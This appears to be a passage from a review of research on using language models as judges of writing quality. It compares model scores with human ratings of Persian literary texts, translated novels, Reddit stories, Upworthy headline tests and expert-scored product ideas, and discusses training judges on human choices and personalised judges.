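A study of Persian writing contradicts the simplest version of the critics' view, that model judges miss anything original. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, compared seven models with five human raters on 200 short literary texts, many only a sentence long. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings.

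| Quality | Human-written texts | AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Overall creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The models matched people best on originality and worst on whether a text moved or pleased its readers. The texts, rated on a three-point scale, were too short for much plot or character, so the result may not carry over to stories.

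Modarres and colleagues tried to improve the judging by showing a model examples that people had already scored, taking the majority vote of three models, and having three models debate their scores. None consistently beat the best single model, as one would expect if the models make the same mistakes. But the wording of the questions mattered a great deal. When the researchers paraphrased the questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new scores for elaboration had a correlation of only 0.36 with its earlier ones.

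The number of distinct content words in a text had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of elaboration. On the human-written texts, this count was significantly more accurate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest judge overall. People seem to treat the amount of detail as a large part of elaboration. Elaboration was also the quality on which Llama best matched readers of the Reddit stories, so some of a model judge's apparent skill may come from rating qualities that a short script can measure.

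Models differ in how much they favour AI text. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), an earlier study that supplied the Persian texts, found that GPT-4o tended to score AI texts above human ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores were closer to those of the human raters.

### Translated novels

Newer model judges have also had trouble with literary prose. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. Fifteen keen readers compared the published human translations into English with versions by a team of AI agents. When they read passages of about 300 words side by side, they preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%). Gemini scored the same passages using a published method for judging literary translation, and gave the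 machine versions an average of 0.996 and the human ones 0.920.

Gemini's scores had a Kendall correlation of −0.12 with the readers' preferences, so Gemini tended slightly to favor the versions that readers liked less. The correlation was the same when Ferstler and colleagues kept only the passages on which both readers agreed, so differences in taste can't account for the mismatch. A prejudice against machines can't account for it either. Readers usually preferred the version they thought was human, but they identified the machine version in only 17 of 30 cases, about as often as they would have by guessing.

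The machine translations had an unfair advantage because the agents had revised their drafts using a modified version of the same judging method, which accounts for some of that near-perfect score. The machine versions also scored higher on two other automatic measures of translation quality that weren't used in the revision, though by smaller margins.

Gemini may not have been rewarding polish here, since readers found the human translations more fluent and Gemini missed the rough passages in the machine ones. After reading excerpts of about 30 pages, they chose the human version 19 times out of 30, and in 15 of those cases they gave smoothness as a reason. They marked about 101 words in every thousand as poor in the machine translations and 43 in the human ones. One reader complained of having to "stop and reread parts". However, the preference over whole excerpts was not statistically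 significant, and the two readers of each book agreed on the better version for only 6 of the 15 books.

### Agreement among models

People who can judge both a foreign novel and its translation are scarce and expensive, so some researchers check one model judge against another. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) had four models compare six translation systems. The models agreed on 88.9% of the rankings, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the scores reflect real differences in quality.

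In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a test of AI-written reviews of academic research, two model judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, including those on which they matched experts poorly. The experts agreed with one another 86% of the time on overall usefulness, so the quality of the reviews wasn't simply a matter of taste. The paper's explanation is that both models favor fluent, well-formatted text and give too little weight to whether the cited research supports the claims.

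The highest figure of this kind for fiction comes from *SAGE* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), a system that scores stories on twelve qualities such as psychological depth and moral reflection. Its two raters, both GPT-5-mini, agreed more than 94% of the time. Wang and Zhou describe the reliability as comparable to expert literary criticism, but no human critic scored the stories. The second rater worked without the first one's output according to the paper's main text, but received it according to the appendix.

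The definition of agreement was also generous. Two scores on the 1-to-5 scale counted as agreeing if they were within half a point of each other. The 50 classic stories' emotional depth scores had a standard deviation of only 0.31. Two unrelated sets of scores with that spread would be within half a point of each other about 75% of the time.

Wang and Zhou had GPT-5-mini score every story in two ways: from the text without a title or author, and from the title and author alone, relying on what critics had said. The average scores were 3.74 and 3.72. Wang and Zhou see this as an encouraging sign that close reading and critical reputation lead to the same verdict, though they grant that the model may recognise famous works by their style. But 20 of the 100 stories were AI-generated and had no critical reputation. The averages could hide larger differences for individual stories, but scores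 that barely change without the text are weak evidence that the model assessed the writing.

SAGE ranked the AI stories last, which goes against the idea that model judges always favour machine text. The classics averaged 4.02, pulp magazine stories 3.85 and the AI stories 2.83. But the comparison put the AI stories at a disadvantage. The classics were by writers such as Kafka, Joyce and Chekhov, whose reputations the model had learned in training. The AI stories came from open models, and Wang and Zhou had chosen half of them for their average or low human ratings.

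## The view that judges must be trained on human choices

Most of the poor results for model judges come from general models working from a prompt. Some researchers attribute these results to the models' training data, which includes plenty of advice about good writing but few records of which story or headline readers chose. The models' judgments are therefore a weak guide to readers' choices. On this view, training a model on such records fixes much of the problem, and a small trained judge can beat a far larger model that is only prompted.

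### Story pairs from Reddit votes

The main evidence on fiction comes from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. One user posts a premise, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* pairs stories written for the same premise and labels the one with more upvotes as the winner.

Raw vote counts would make poor labels because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the winner had appeared after the loser. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, and pairs in which the winner led by less than 25% of its own upvotes. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a judge could have scored well just by choosing the longer story. They removed pairs until the winner was equally likely to be the longer or the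 shorter story.

This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. The corrections made a clear difference. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at about 65% accuracy on the test pairs. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but no length correction, reached about 70% and strongly favoured longer stories.

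| Judge | Trained on the Reddit pairs? | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 70% |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 73% |
| Llama 8B, giving each story a score | Yes | 78% |
| Qwen 7B, naming the winner | Yes | 78% |

Fein and colleagues gave the off-the-shelf judges a fair chance. They tried several prompts for each family of models, including some that asked directly which story would get more upvotes, and kept the best. They also showed the judges each pair of stories in both orders.

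Training raised an 8B Llama model's score by about 20 points, but the trained judges beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only five. With 2,480 pairs, that gap is too large to attribute to chance. Fein and colleagues still consider it small enough for leading off-the-shelf judges to be a workable substitute when nobody has collected human preferences.

Fein and colleagues did not estimate how often human readers would agree with the labels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 22% of pairs a better judge could get right. Some labels are probably close to random, since a story with 14 upvotes counts as better than one with 10.

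The test stories come from the same forum as the training stories, so Fein and colleagues also tried their Llama judge on stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, 64 for each of 40 premises. The judge ranked the stories for each premise, and 46 crowd workers compared its first choice with its last. The workers preferred the first choice 57% of the time and the last 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance as a judge.

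A 57% success rate is modest for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. The judge had learned from human writing, and what it learned may transfer poorly to AI stories. The workers' tastes may also have differed widely. If they agreed with each other as weakly as the general readers in the story experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues (a kappa of 0.08), even the best possible judge would match their choices only about 64% of the time.

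### Turning choices into scores

The Llama judge, like the reward model behind Meta's AdLlama, uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns the difference between two scores into a chance of winning. Suppose a judge currently gives story A a score of 1.2 and story B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that A wins is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$, or 69%. Training compares this prediction with the recorded choice through a penalty:

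$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{winner beats loser})$$

The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if readers chose A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if they chose B. The training algorithm changes the model's weights to reduce the total loss over all pairs. An unexpected result has a stronger effect on the two scores than an expected one, in proportion to how unlikely the result was (0.69 if readers chose B, 0.31 if they chose A). Because the model computes the score from the text, it can then score a story that nobody has voted on.

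The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself and can't serve as a pass mark without further checks. The model also puts all work on one scale. If half the readers love story A and half love story B, the two stories get equal scores, just as they would if no reader had a preference.

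### Training on the wrong choices

A judge trained on thousands of human preferences can still be poor at judging fiction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tested six public reward models on LitBench and found accuracies from 57% to 70%. Gemma 3 12B, a general model given only a prompt, scored 67%, higher than five of the six. Li and colleagues then trained Gemma on 60,000 pairs that mixed some LitBench stories with chat, code, maths and safety. The best version reached just under 70%, well below the 78% that another study reported for judges trained on the stories alone. The two studies used different base models and training methods, so the mixture may not explain the whole gap.

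Li and colleagues tested only open models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025. Trained judges may therefore have a smaller lead on LitBench over the best models of late 2026.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, introduced a harder test, WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts in genres from poetry to advertising copy. They first removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors, so a judge couldn't succeed just by spotting mistakes. Trained annotators then scored the texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair was included only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point.

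Fourteen off-the-shelf judges averaged 53.9%, barely better than guessing. Four reward models that give only a score averaged 52.7%. These four had not learned from choices between pieces of creative writing, and Nvidia built one of them, AceMath-7B, for mathematics. Their result is therefore better evidence that skill at judging other kinds of answer doesn't carry over to creative work than it is evidence against training judges on human choices.

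Individual models' scores also varied widely around the averages. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 68.7% on the English pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the Chinese pairs. With 600 pairs, a score that far below 50% shows that o3 tended to choose the text the annotators liked less.

RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it chooses, did much better than the other reward models, scoring 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging creative work may require this kind of reasoning, but one model's success is not enough to settle whether it does. Two other RM-R1 models also reason in writing, and they scored between 50% and 63%. On LitBench, training a judge to reason before its verdict lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%.

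The benchmark has its own flaws. Two reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying mistake. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the winning English texts varied about three times as much in length as the losing ones, so the matching must have been loose.

In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to judge stories. Its accuracy at picking the best of four stories, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time, rose from 53.5% to 75.0%. GPT-4o, the best model without this training, scored 66.3%.

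However, human choices made up only a small part of that training. About 6,000 of the 100,000 pairs used readership counts from Douban, a Chinese website. Another 30,000 matched a human story with a version that a model had deliberately made worse. A model chose the winner in roughly half of all pairs. Most of the test labels also began as votes by four models, and people then checked those votes. Some of the 21-point gain may therefore come from learning to agree with other models.

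A separate check by Xia and colleagues avoids this problem. People ranked 16 AI stories for each of about 100 premises, and each judge picked one story per premise. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, the trained judges picked the story that people had ranked lower less than 30% of the time.

Adding judges doesn't seem to substitute for training them on human choices. In *LLMAdBench*, a majority vote of eight off-the-shelf judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted people's ad preferences less accurately than an 8B model trained on such preferences. Five of the eight judges agreed closely with each other, so their extra votes added little information.

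### Asking about headlines and training on clicks

The largest measured gap between asking a model to judge and training it on human choices comes from headlines. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026), both of the company Sigmine, used old A/B tests from the news site Upworthy. In each test, Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article, with the same image, and recorded how many people saw and clicked each one. Because Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, a difference in clicks within a test reflects the wording rather than the story.

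Jung and An trained on tests from before October 2014 and checked the results on later ones. From each later test they took the two headlines whose click rates differed most clearly, as long as the difference was statistically significant, which gave 2,892 pairs. The table shows how often each judge picked the headline with more clicks.

| Judge | What it had to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | A question about which headline it would click | 53.7% |
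| Claude Opus 5.5 | A question about which headline got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Word-count classifier | Training on past winners | 69.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Training on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Training on clicks | 86.5% |

The 53.7% makes the benefit of training look slightly larger than it is, because it comes from a version of Qwen3 8B not tuned for answering questions. But the chat version scored only about 56% on most of the same pairs. Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of late 2026, scored less than three points higher than a classifier that uses only words and word pairs.

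Better prompting helped but did not close the gap. Opus 5.5 reached 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs when it reasoned at length and voted five times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 62.8% to 71.2% when each prompt included ten similar pairs with their real winners. Even the trained 0.6B model, about a thirteenth the size of the 8B model, beat both.

The training method comes from work on predicting survey answers. The prompt lists up to eight headlines from one test as options A, B, C and so on, and asks which one readers clicked the most. The model assigns a probability $p_j$ to each letter. The target $q_j$ is that headline's share of the click rates, where $c_j$ is its clicks and $n_j$ the number of times readers saw it:

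$$q_j = \frac{c_j/n_j}{\sum_k c_k/n_k}, \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

For example, in one pair from the later tests, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%, and "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had 0.27%. If these were the only headlines in a training test, their targets would be 0.82 and 0.18. A model that gave each headline a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.22, and the loss would fall to zero as its probabilities approached the targets. With two headlines, the predicted probabilities have the same form as in the Bradley–Terry model, but the target is a share of clicks instead of a single winner.

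Using shares also keeps an article's popularity from counting in a headline's favor, since every headline in a test leads to the same article. Jung and An had expected a different method, which fits the raw counts of views and clicks, to do better. It scored 87.4%, close enough to the score of the share-based method that the difference could be chance. The choice of method seems to matter much less than training on clicks at all.

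Earlier work on online behaviour also supports this view. Jung and An cite PersuasionBench, in which Singh and colleagues had models pick which of two tweets by the same brand got more likes. GPT-4o was right 60–62% of the time with ten examples in its prompt, while a 13B model trained on like counts was right 76–81% of the time. The tweets weren't randomly assigned, so one could have got more likes for reasons unrelated to its wording, such as timing.

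LOLA, a method by Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng for running content experiments, used the same Upworthy archive. Its trained 8B model picked the best headline in 46.86% of tests. A much simpler regression on numerical summaries of the text did so in 46.28%, so training on clicks can work well without a large model.

### The question-headline mistake

Jung and An also looked for patterns in the wrong answers. In the real tests, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to those without one (a correlation of −0.17 with winning). The untrained Qwen3 8B tended to choose them (+0.08). Opus 5.5 tended to avoid them, but less than half as strongly as readers did (−0.07). The 8B model trained on click shares matched the readers almost exactly, at −0.18.

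The untrained model still favoured questions when the prompt asked which headline got the higher click rate, so the wording of the prompt doesn't explain the mistake. Jung and An say its answers reflect stated preferences, meaning what people say they like. However, they surveyed no readers, so people might not make the same mistake.

Jung and An retrained a related model without any question headlines, and its accuracy on pairs that contained them did not fall, so a single rule about question marks does not explain the advantage of training. They ran the tests for these patterns after seeing the results, so the findings about the patterns are less certain than the overall gap in accuracy.

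### Behaviour that the text doesn't explain

Training helped much less with some other kinds of behaviour. Jung and An repeated the comparison on logs from a news site and two short-video platforms, training a separate model for each and using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the untrained judge.

| Behaviour | Information given | Guessing | Sonnet 5.5, asked | Trained 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes per view, short videos | Title, category and description of images | 50% | 58.0% | 78.0% |
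| News clicks | Headlines | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| News clicks | Headlines and the reader's past clicks | 22% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| Watch time, short videos | Captions | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Watch time, short videos | Captions and the viewer's history | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |

For news, giving the judges a reader's past clicks improved both by about nine points, and with that history, training gave no detectable advantage. An article's appeal depends heavily on the reader, and Sonnet could infer a reader's interests from ten earlier headlines without special training. For watch time, captions seem to contain little of what keeps someone watching. The viewer's history helped Sonnet but not the trained model, which may have failed to learn how to use it.

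The result for likes is less clear. In a larger sample, the trained model predicted the answer from titles and categories 71.8% of the time, but video length alone predicted it 68.6% of the time. The platform's recommendation system also determined who saw each video, so the model may have learned partly from the effects of that system. Only the headline data came from randomised tests of wording.

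### What the records measure

A judge that predicts votes or clicks more accurately does not necessarily judge quality better. Ying and colleagues criticise LitBench for treating upvotes as preference when they also reflect popularity and timing. The timing rule answers only part of that criticism. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that social motives affect voting and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. They read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a twist, a punchline or surprising humour. A judge trained on these votes may learn what pleases one forum and undervalue a quiet story that experts would admire.

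Clicks are an even weaker sign of quality. Jung and An note that readers may dislike clickbait and still click on it, and that someone could use their model to produce more of it. The trained model is the better judge for a publisher that wants clicks, but its 86.5% score is very little evidence that it can help an editor who wants accurate or well-written headlines. The remedy would be to train on different choices, such as those of experts, which cost far more to collect than votes or clicks.

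The headline tests also date from 2013 to 2015 and come from one English-language publisher whose readers arrived mostly through social media. When Jung and An trained a model only on tests from before late June 2013 and checked it on tests from 2015, its accuracy fell by about four points. That version had far less training data, which may explain much of the drop. None of the headline results show how well the model would work for another publisher or for readers in 2026.

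The models' general training data could have included the public archive, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. Given the first half of each of 600 headlines, the untrained 8B model completed only one exactly. If Opus 5.5 had memorized any winners, that would have helped the untrained side and narrowed the gap.

The accuracy figures are higher than they would be in daily use because they cover only clearly separated pairs. About a third of the later tests contained no such pair. Across all the later tests, including those with close results, the trained model picked the most-clicked headline 46.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing. Some of the narrow wins were probably luck, so no judge could have predicted them all. Jung and An did not run Opus 5.5 on this task, to save money, so how it compares with the trained model here is unknown.

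Among the clearly separated pairs, training gave an advantage on the harder cases as well as the easy ones. The trained 0.6B model beat Opus 5.5 by 9.6 points on the third of pairs with the largest differences in click rate, and by 12.4 points on the third with the smallest.

In practice, the amount of available data limits this approach. The 8B model was trained on 7,537 sets of headlines. Its accuracy was 84.5% with half of that data and 77.8% with a quarter, less than six points above Opus 5.5. A publisher with only a few hundred past tests might gain little over an off-the-shelf judge.

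## The view that there is no single standard to match

Anyone who trains a judge on human choices has to decide whose choices to use. A judge trained on Reddit votes and one trained on literary editors' verdicts would often disagree about the same story, and more data of either kind wouldn't settle which was right. Some researchers conclude that calling a judge "reliable" means little without specifying whose judgment it should match. Experts disagree with one another and with ordinary readers, and their judgments differ from behavioural outcomes. These researchers think much of this variation reflects differences in what people value, so averaging the judgments loses information.

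### Same story, different weights

Two readers can agree about every feature of a story and still disagree about whether it is good. Suppose both score story A 5 for surprise and 2 for clarity, and story B 2 for surprise and 4 for clarity. If the first reader puts 70% of the weight on surprise and the second puts 70% on clarity, the first will prefer story A and the second will prefer story B.

| Reader | Story A | Story B |
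|---|---|---|
| Cares mostly about surprise | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6 |
| Cares mostly about clarity | 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9 | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4 |

A judge that weighs the two qualities equally gives A 3.5 and B 3.0, so it ranks A higher, as the first reader does. Studying the stories more closely wouldn't help it agree with both readers.

The same people can also reach opposite verdicts on different criteria. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos had 58 people with creative-writing backgrounds rank endings for 25 Japanese stories. The readers ranked the endings co-written by people and AI first for quality and last for originality.

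An example from Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, shows how the weights given to different criteria can affect a model judge's verdict. A user asked for a short story about moving from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One response had four metaphors in its first five sentences, and a professional writer called it "excessive to the point of parody". The judge behind EQ-Bench, a public creative-writing leaderboard, chose that response over a plainer one. It rated the ornate story higher on seven of nine criteria, but rated the plainer one better at avoiding verbosity and "poetic overload". Heavier weights on those two criteria might therefore have changed the result. The weights don't fully explain the disagreement with the writer, however, because the judge also rated the ornate story as more coherent, while the writer thought its ending was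 close to gibberish.

### Professional writers and casual readers

Surge AI's leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, is based on more than 5,000 blind comparisons of model responses by screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other experienced writers. The EQ-Bench judge, a version of Claude 3.7, agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". The phrase "as little as" suggests that this is the lowest figure, and Surge AI gives no average. The company also argues that voters on public leaderboards decide in seconds and reward confident, polished prose, but it gives no figures comparing the voters' rankings with the writers'.

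Chakrabarty and colleagues do have such figures for trained writers and general readers. When the AI models worked from a prompt alone, the trained writers tended to reject excerpts that an AI detector flagged as machine-written. The odds that they would choose an excerpt for its quality fell by a factor of about seven from the bottom to the top of the detector's scale. General readers did not show this aversion. Stylistic features, mainly clichés, accounted for about 16% of the link between detection and the trained writers' preferences. The two groups were therefore responding to different things, and random choices by the general readers can't explain all of their disagreement. Experts and general readers split in the same direction over the five-sentence stories in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues.

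Readers' ratings also depend on who they think wrote the work. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University recruited 1,682 adults and, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gave each of them one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written the story. The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). Stories labeled as human also scored higher, whoever had written them. The highest ratings went to AI stories that readers thought were human, according to the publisher in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

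This is weaker evidence that readers prefer AI fiction than a sample of 1,682 people would suggest. Each person read only one story, so nobody chose between a human story and an AI one. There were also only three human stories and three AI ones. With so few, even a result in which every story from one group outscored every story from the other would happen by chance one time in ten. The result may reflect those six stories more than ChatGPT's fiction in general.

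The label effect is the change in readers' opinion of a text when its supposed author changes, so it doesn't depend on which stories were better. Without labels, readers were poor at identifying the author. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that 424 people in one follow-up experiment were right 40% of the time and 481 people in another were right 52% of the time. Checking a judge against blind ratings is therefore a different test from checking it against ratings by readers who know the author, even if the readers are the same people.

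Readers' ratings can also change without a change in their behaviour. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as human or AI writing. The AI label lowered their assessment of the story, but it did not reduce the money or effort they would spend to finish reading it.

### Three hundred product ideas

Experts with similar qualifications can disagree as much as experts and amateurs do. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,109 expert scores on 307 product ideas. AI systems wrote the ideas, each based on a US patent in language processing, computer science or materials chemistry. Each field had between four and twelve experts, all with at least five years' experience in it. They scored the ideas on six qualities, using a written description of what each score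 meant. For innovativeness, for instance, a 1 meant a well-known application and a 5 meant a clearly innovative and potentially groundbreaking idea.

The experts' agreement on exact scores was often close to zero. Krippendorff's alpha for specificity, meaning how clearly the reader could picture the product, was 0.06 in language processing and 0.04 in materials chemistry. For whether the product met a real business need, it was −0.23 and 0.05. The experts agreed more on innovativeness, at 0.33 and 0.46. This is a little surprising, since novelty seems more a matter of taste than clarity does.

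A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean that experts prefer different ideas. Suppose a strict expert gives three ideas scores of 1, 1 and 2, and a lenient one gives the same ideas 3, 3 and 4. They rank the ideas identically. But each idea's two scores differ by 2, so the observed disagreement is 2² = 4, while the average squared difference between any two of the six scores is 2.93. That gives

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{4}{2.93} = -0.36$$

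which is worse than chance. Hirota and colleagues did find large differences in strictness, especially on need and market size.

The scale for competitive advantage caused a separate problem because it combined two questions: whether the idea would be hard for rivals to copy, and whether the patented technology was essential to it. A score of 2 meant that the technology was essential but the idea was not hard to copy, and a 3 meant the opposite. Two experts who gave adjacent scores of 2 and 3 had therefore disagreed on both questions.

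To adjust for differences in strictness, Hirota and colleagues listed the ideas each expert scored above that expert's own median. They compared two experts' lists by dividing the number of ideas on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap was 0.71 in one case and only 0.33 in another. They conclude that experts agree more about which ideas are strong than about exact scores.

That conclusion is plausible, but alpha and list overlap have different chance levels. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would have an overlap of about 0.33 but an alpha of about 0. Ties can raise the chance overlap further, because a four-point scale puts many ideas exactly at the median. If tied ideas count as above the median and each list contains two thirds of the ideas, random lists overlap by 0.5. Some of the higher overlaps probably reflect shared judgment, but comparing them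 directly with alpha exaggerates how much.

### Copying one expert

If experts apply different standards, a judge might do better by learning one person's standard than by learning an average. Hirota and colleagues tested this with three kinds of prompt. The first contained only the scoring rubric. The second also included up to nine example ideas scored by other experts in the same field. The third, the personalised judge, instead used examples scored by the expert whose score the model had to predict. The examples always came from different patents than the idea being scored. Each model scored each idea three times, and the majority score was its final score.

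Judges given only the rubric had near-zero agreement with the experts on many qualities. Mixed histories usually helped. Personalised histories helped more on most qualities across four Qwen3 models, and the advantage was larger for the bigger models. For GPT-5 mini, the table shows alpha, which measures agreement on exact scores. For the Qwen3 judges, it shows the share of an expert's top half of ideas that the judge also put in its own top half. Guessing would give an alpha of 0 and a share of about 50%.

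| Quality | Alpha, mixed history | Alpha, personalised | Top-half match, mixed history | Top-half match, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −0.08 | 0.08 | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | −0.04 | −0.01 | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 0.24 | 0.23 | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | −0.03 | −0.12 | 66% | 64% |
| Business need | 0.19 | 0.40 | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 0.05 | 0.26 | 49% | 67% |

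Personalised judges did better, but they were still not good. GPT-5 mini's best alpha was 0.40, and the average top-half match rose only from 58% to 62%. The models' confidence ratings were also little help in identifying errors. Hirota and colleagues asked for a rating from 0 to 100 and discarded predictions below 80, which removed at most about one in 300.

Some of the gain probably comes from learning how strict an expert is. On business need, personalisation doubled GPT-5 mini's alpha but barely changed how well the Qwen3 judges picked an expert's favourites. One expert gave an idea for customising electronic medical records a 2 for innovativeness. The personalised judge also gave it a 2, while the mixed-history judge gave it a 4. Both judges described the idea as a plausible use of the patent, and their explanations differed mainly in how impressive they rated that use. Strictness can't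 explain the gains on technical validity and market size, though, because the top-half match compares ideas only with others rated by the same expert.

The result was reversed for innovativeness, the quality on which the experts agreed most. The mixed-history judges matched 68% of an expert's top half, while the personalised judges matched 56%. Where experts share a standard, a judge may learn it better from nine scores by several people than from nine by one person. If so, whether to personalise depends on the quality being scored, and the view that there is no common standard holds for some qualities more than for others.

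Hirota and colleagues also take the results as evidence that each expert is consistent, but they did not test this directly by having experts score the same idea twice. On competitive advantage, seeing an expert's own past scores did not help GPT-5 mini, so some of the disagreement between experts may be noise. They report that the more two experts agreed, the more alike their personalised judges' explanations were (a correlation of 0.31). But experts who agree supply similar example scores, so their judges would give similar explanations even if the model had learned nothing about how either expert reasons.

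The comparison also favours personalised judges by design. Each judge had to predict one expert's scores, and the mixed-history judge was given none of that expert's past scores. The study therefore shows that an expert's own history predicts that expert's scores better than colleagues' histories do. It leaves open which judge would best match the panel's average or pick the products that would sell.

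### Experts as forecasters

Experts' judgements can be checked against sales figures and changes in people's opinions, and they have often been poor. In *Marketers' Intuitions about the Sales Effectiveness of Advertisements*, Hartnett, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) asked marketers around the world which television ads had sold more, and the marketers did no better than chance. In a conference summary, *How's Your Judgement?*, Hartnett and Kennedy (2017) reported that roughly 700 people at a consumer goods company and its agencies were right in 51% of about 2,200 predictions. With that many predictions, a result this low would be unlikely even if their true accuracy were 55%. Some job roles and experience with the type of product improved predictions by 5 to 10%, but long service and responsibility for approving ads made no difference.

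Political professionals have done little better. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts by 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 laypeople with the messages' measured effects. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, and the test covered 172 messages on 21 issues (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). Both groups performed "barely better than chance" (quoted in Grow Progress, *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*). The web designers who took Dooskin's screenshot test also scored at about chance.

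Expertise sometimes helps. *Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022) asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to predict how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the real effects, although every group overestimated them. Seven messages on one topic are a much narrower test than 172 messages on 21 issues.

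Luck can decide close contests, and probably did in some of the headline tests, so the experts may know something even if their forecasts are near chance. But clearer results can be predictable, as the success of Jung and An's trained model shows.

These studies support the claim that expert judgment and behavioural outcomes are different standards. They also count against the idea that the choice of standard is always open. Marketers may disagree about which of two ads sold more, but there is only one right answer, so someone who wants sales should check a judge's ratings against sales.

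### Clear cases and copied mistakes

Even where taste is the right standard, experts who disagree about most cases can still agree about some. If they split evenly on 80 of 100 pairs of stories and all agree on the other 20, their kappa may be only 0.2. But a judge that gets 10 of those 20 clear pairs wrong has failed by every expert's standard, and differences in taste can't excuse it. Surge AI's metaphor-heavy story was one such clear case, since several of the company's expert writers had unanimously preferred the rival story. Surge AI chose the example to make its point, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

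Experts' tastes can also overlap more than one study suggests. When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model on each author's complete works, trained writers' agreement about quality rose from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67, while general readers' agreement stayed near chance, at 0.12. How much people share a standard depends partly on which pieces they are comparing.

Taken too far, this view makes it impossible to show that any judge is wrong, because someone probably agrees with its scores. A fair test has to name the audience before the results are seen, then check that the audience's scores are consistent enough to match. For a judge personalised to one expert, that means asking the expert to rescore some old work. If the new scores differ widely from the first, they show little consistent preference for the judge to learn.

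A personalised judge can also copy an expert's mistakes. If a marketer picks the better-selling ad 51% of the time, a perfect copy of that marketer will too. If an investor routinely undervalues products for hospitals, a judge that has learned from the investor's past scores will tend to reject the same products, faster and in greater numbers. Copying makes the most sense when the goal is the person's own verdict, as when an editor wants help sorting submissions before reading the most promising ones.

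Measuring behavioural outcomes also requires specifying the audience. The forecasters in the mask study made separate predictions for Republicans and Democrats, and were less accurate about Democrats, partly because the messages had no effect on that group.

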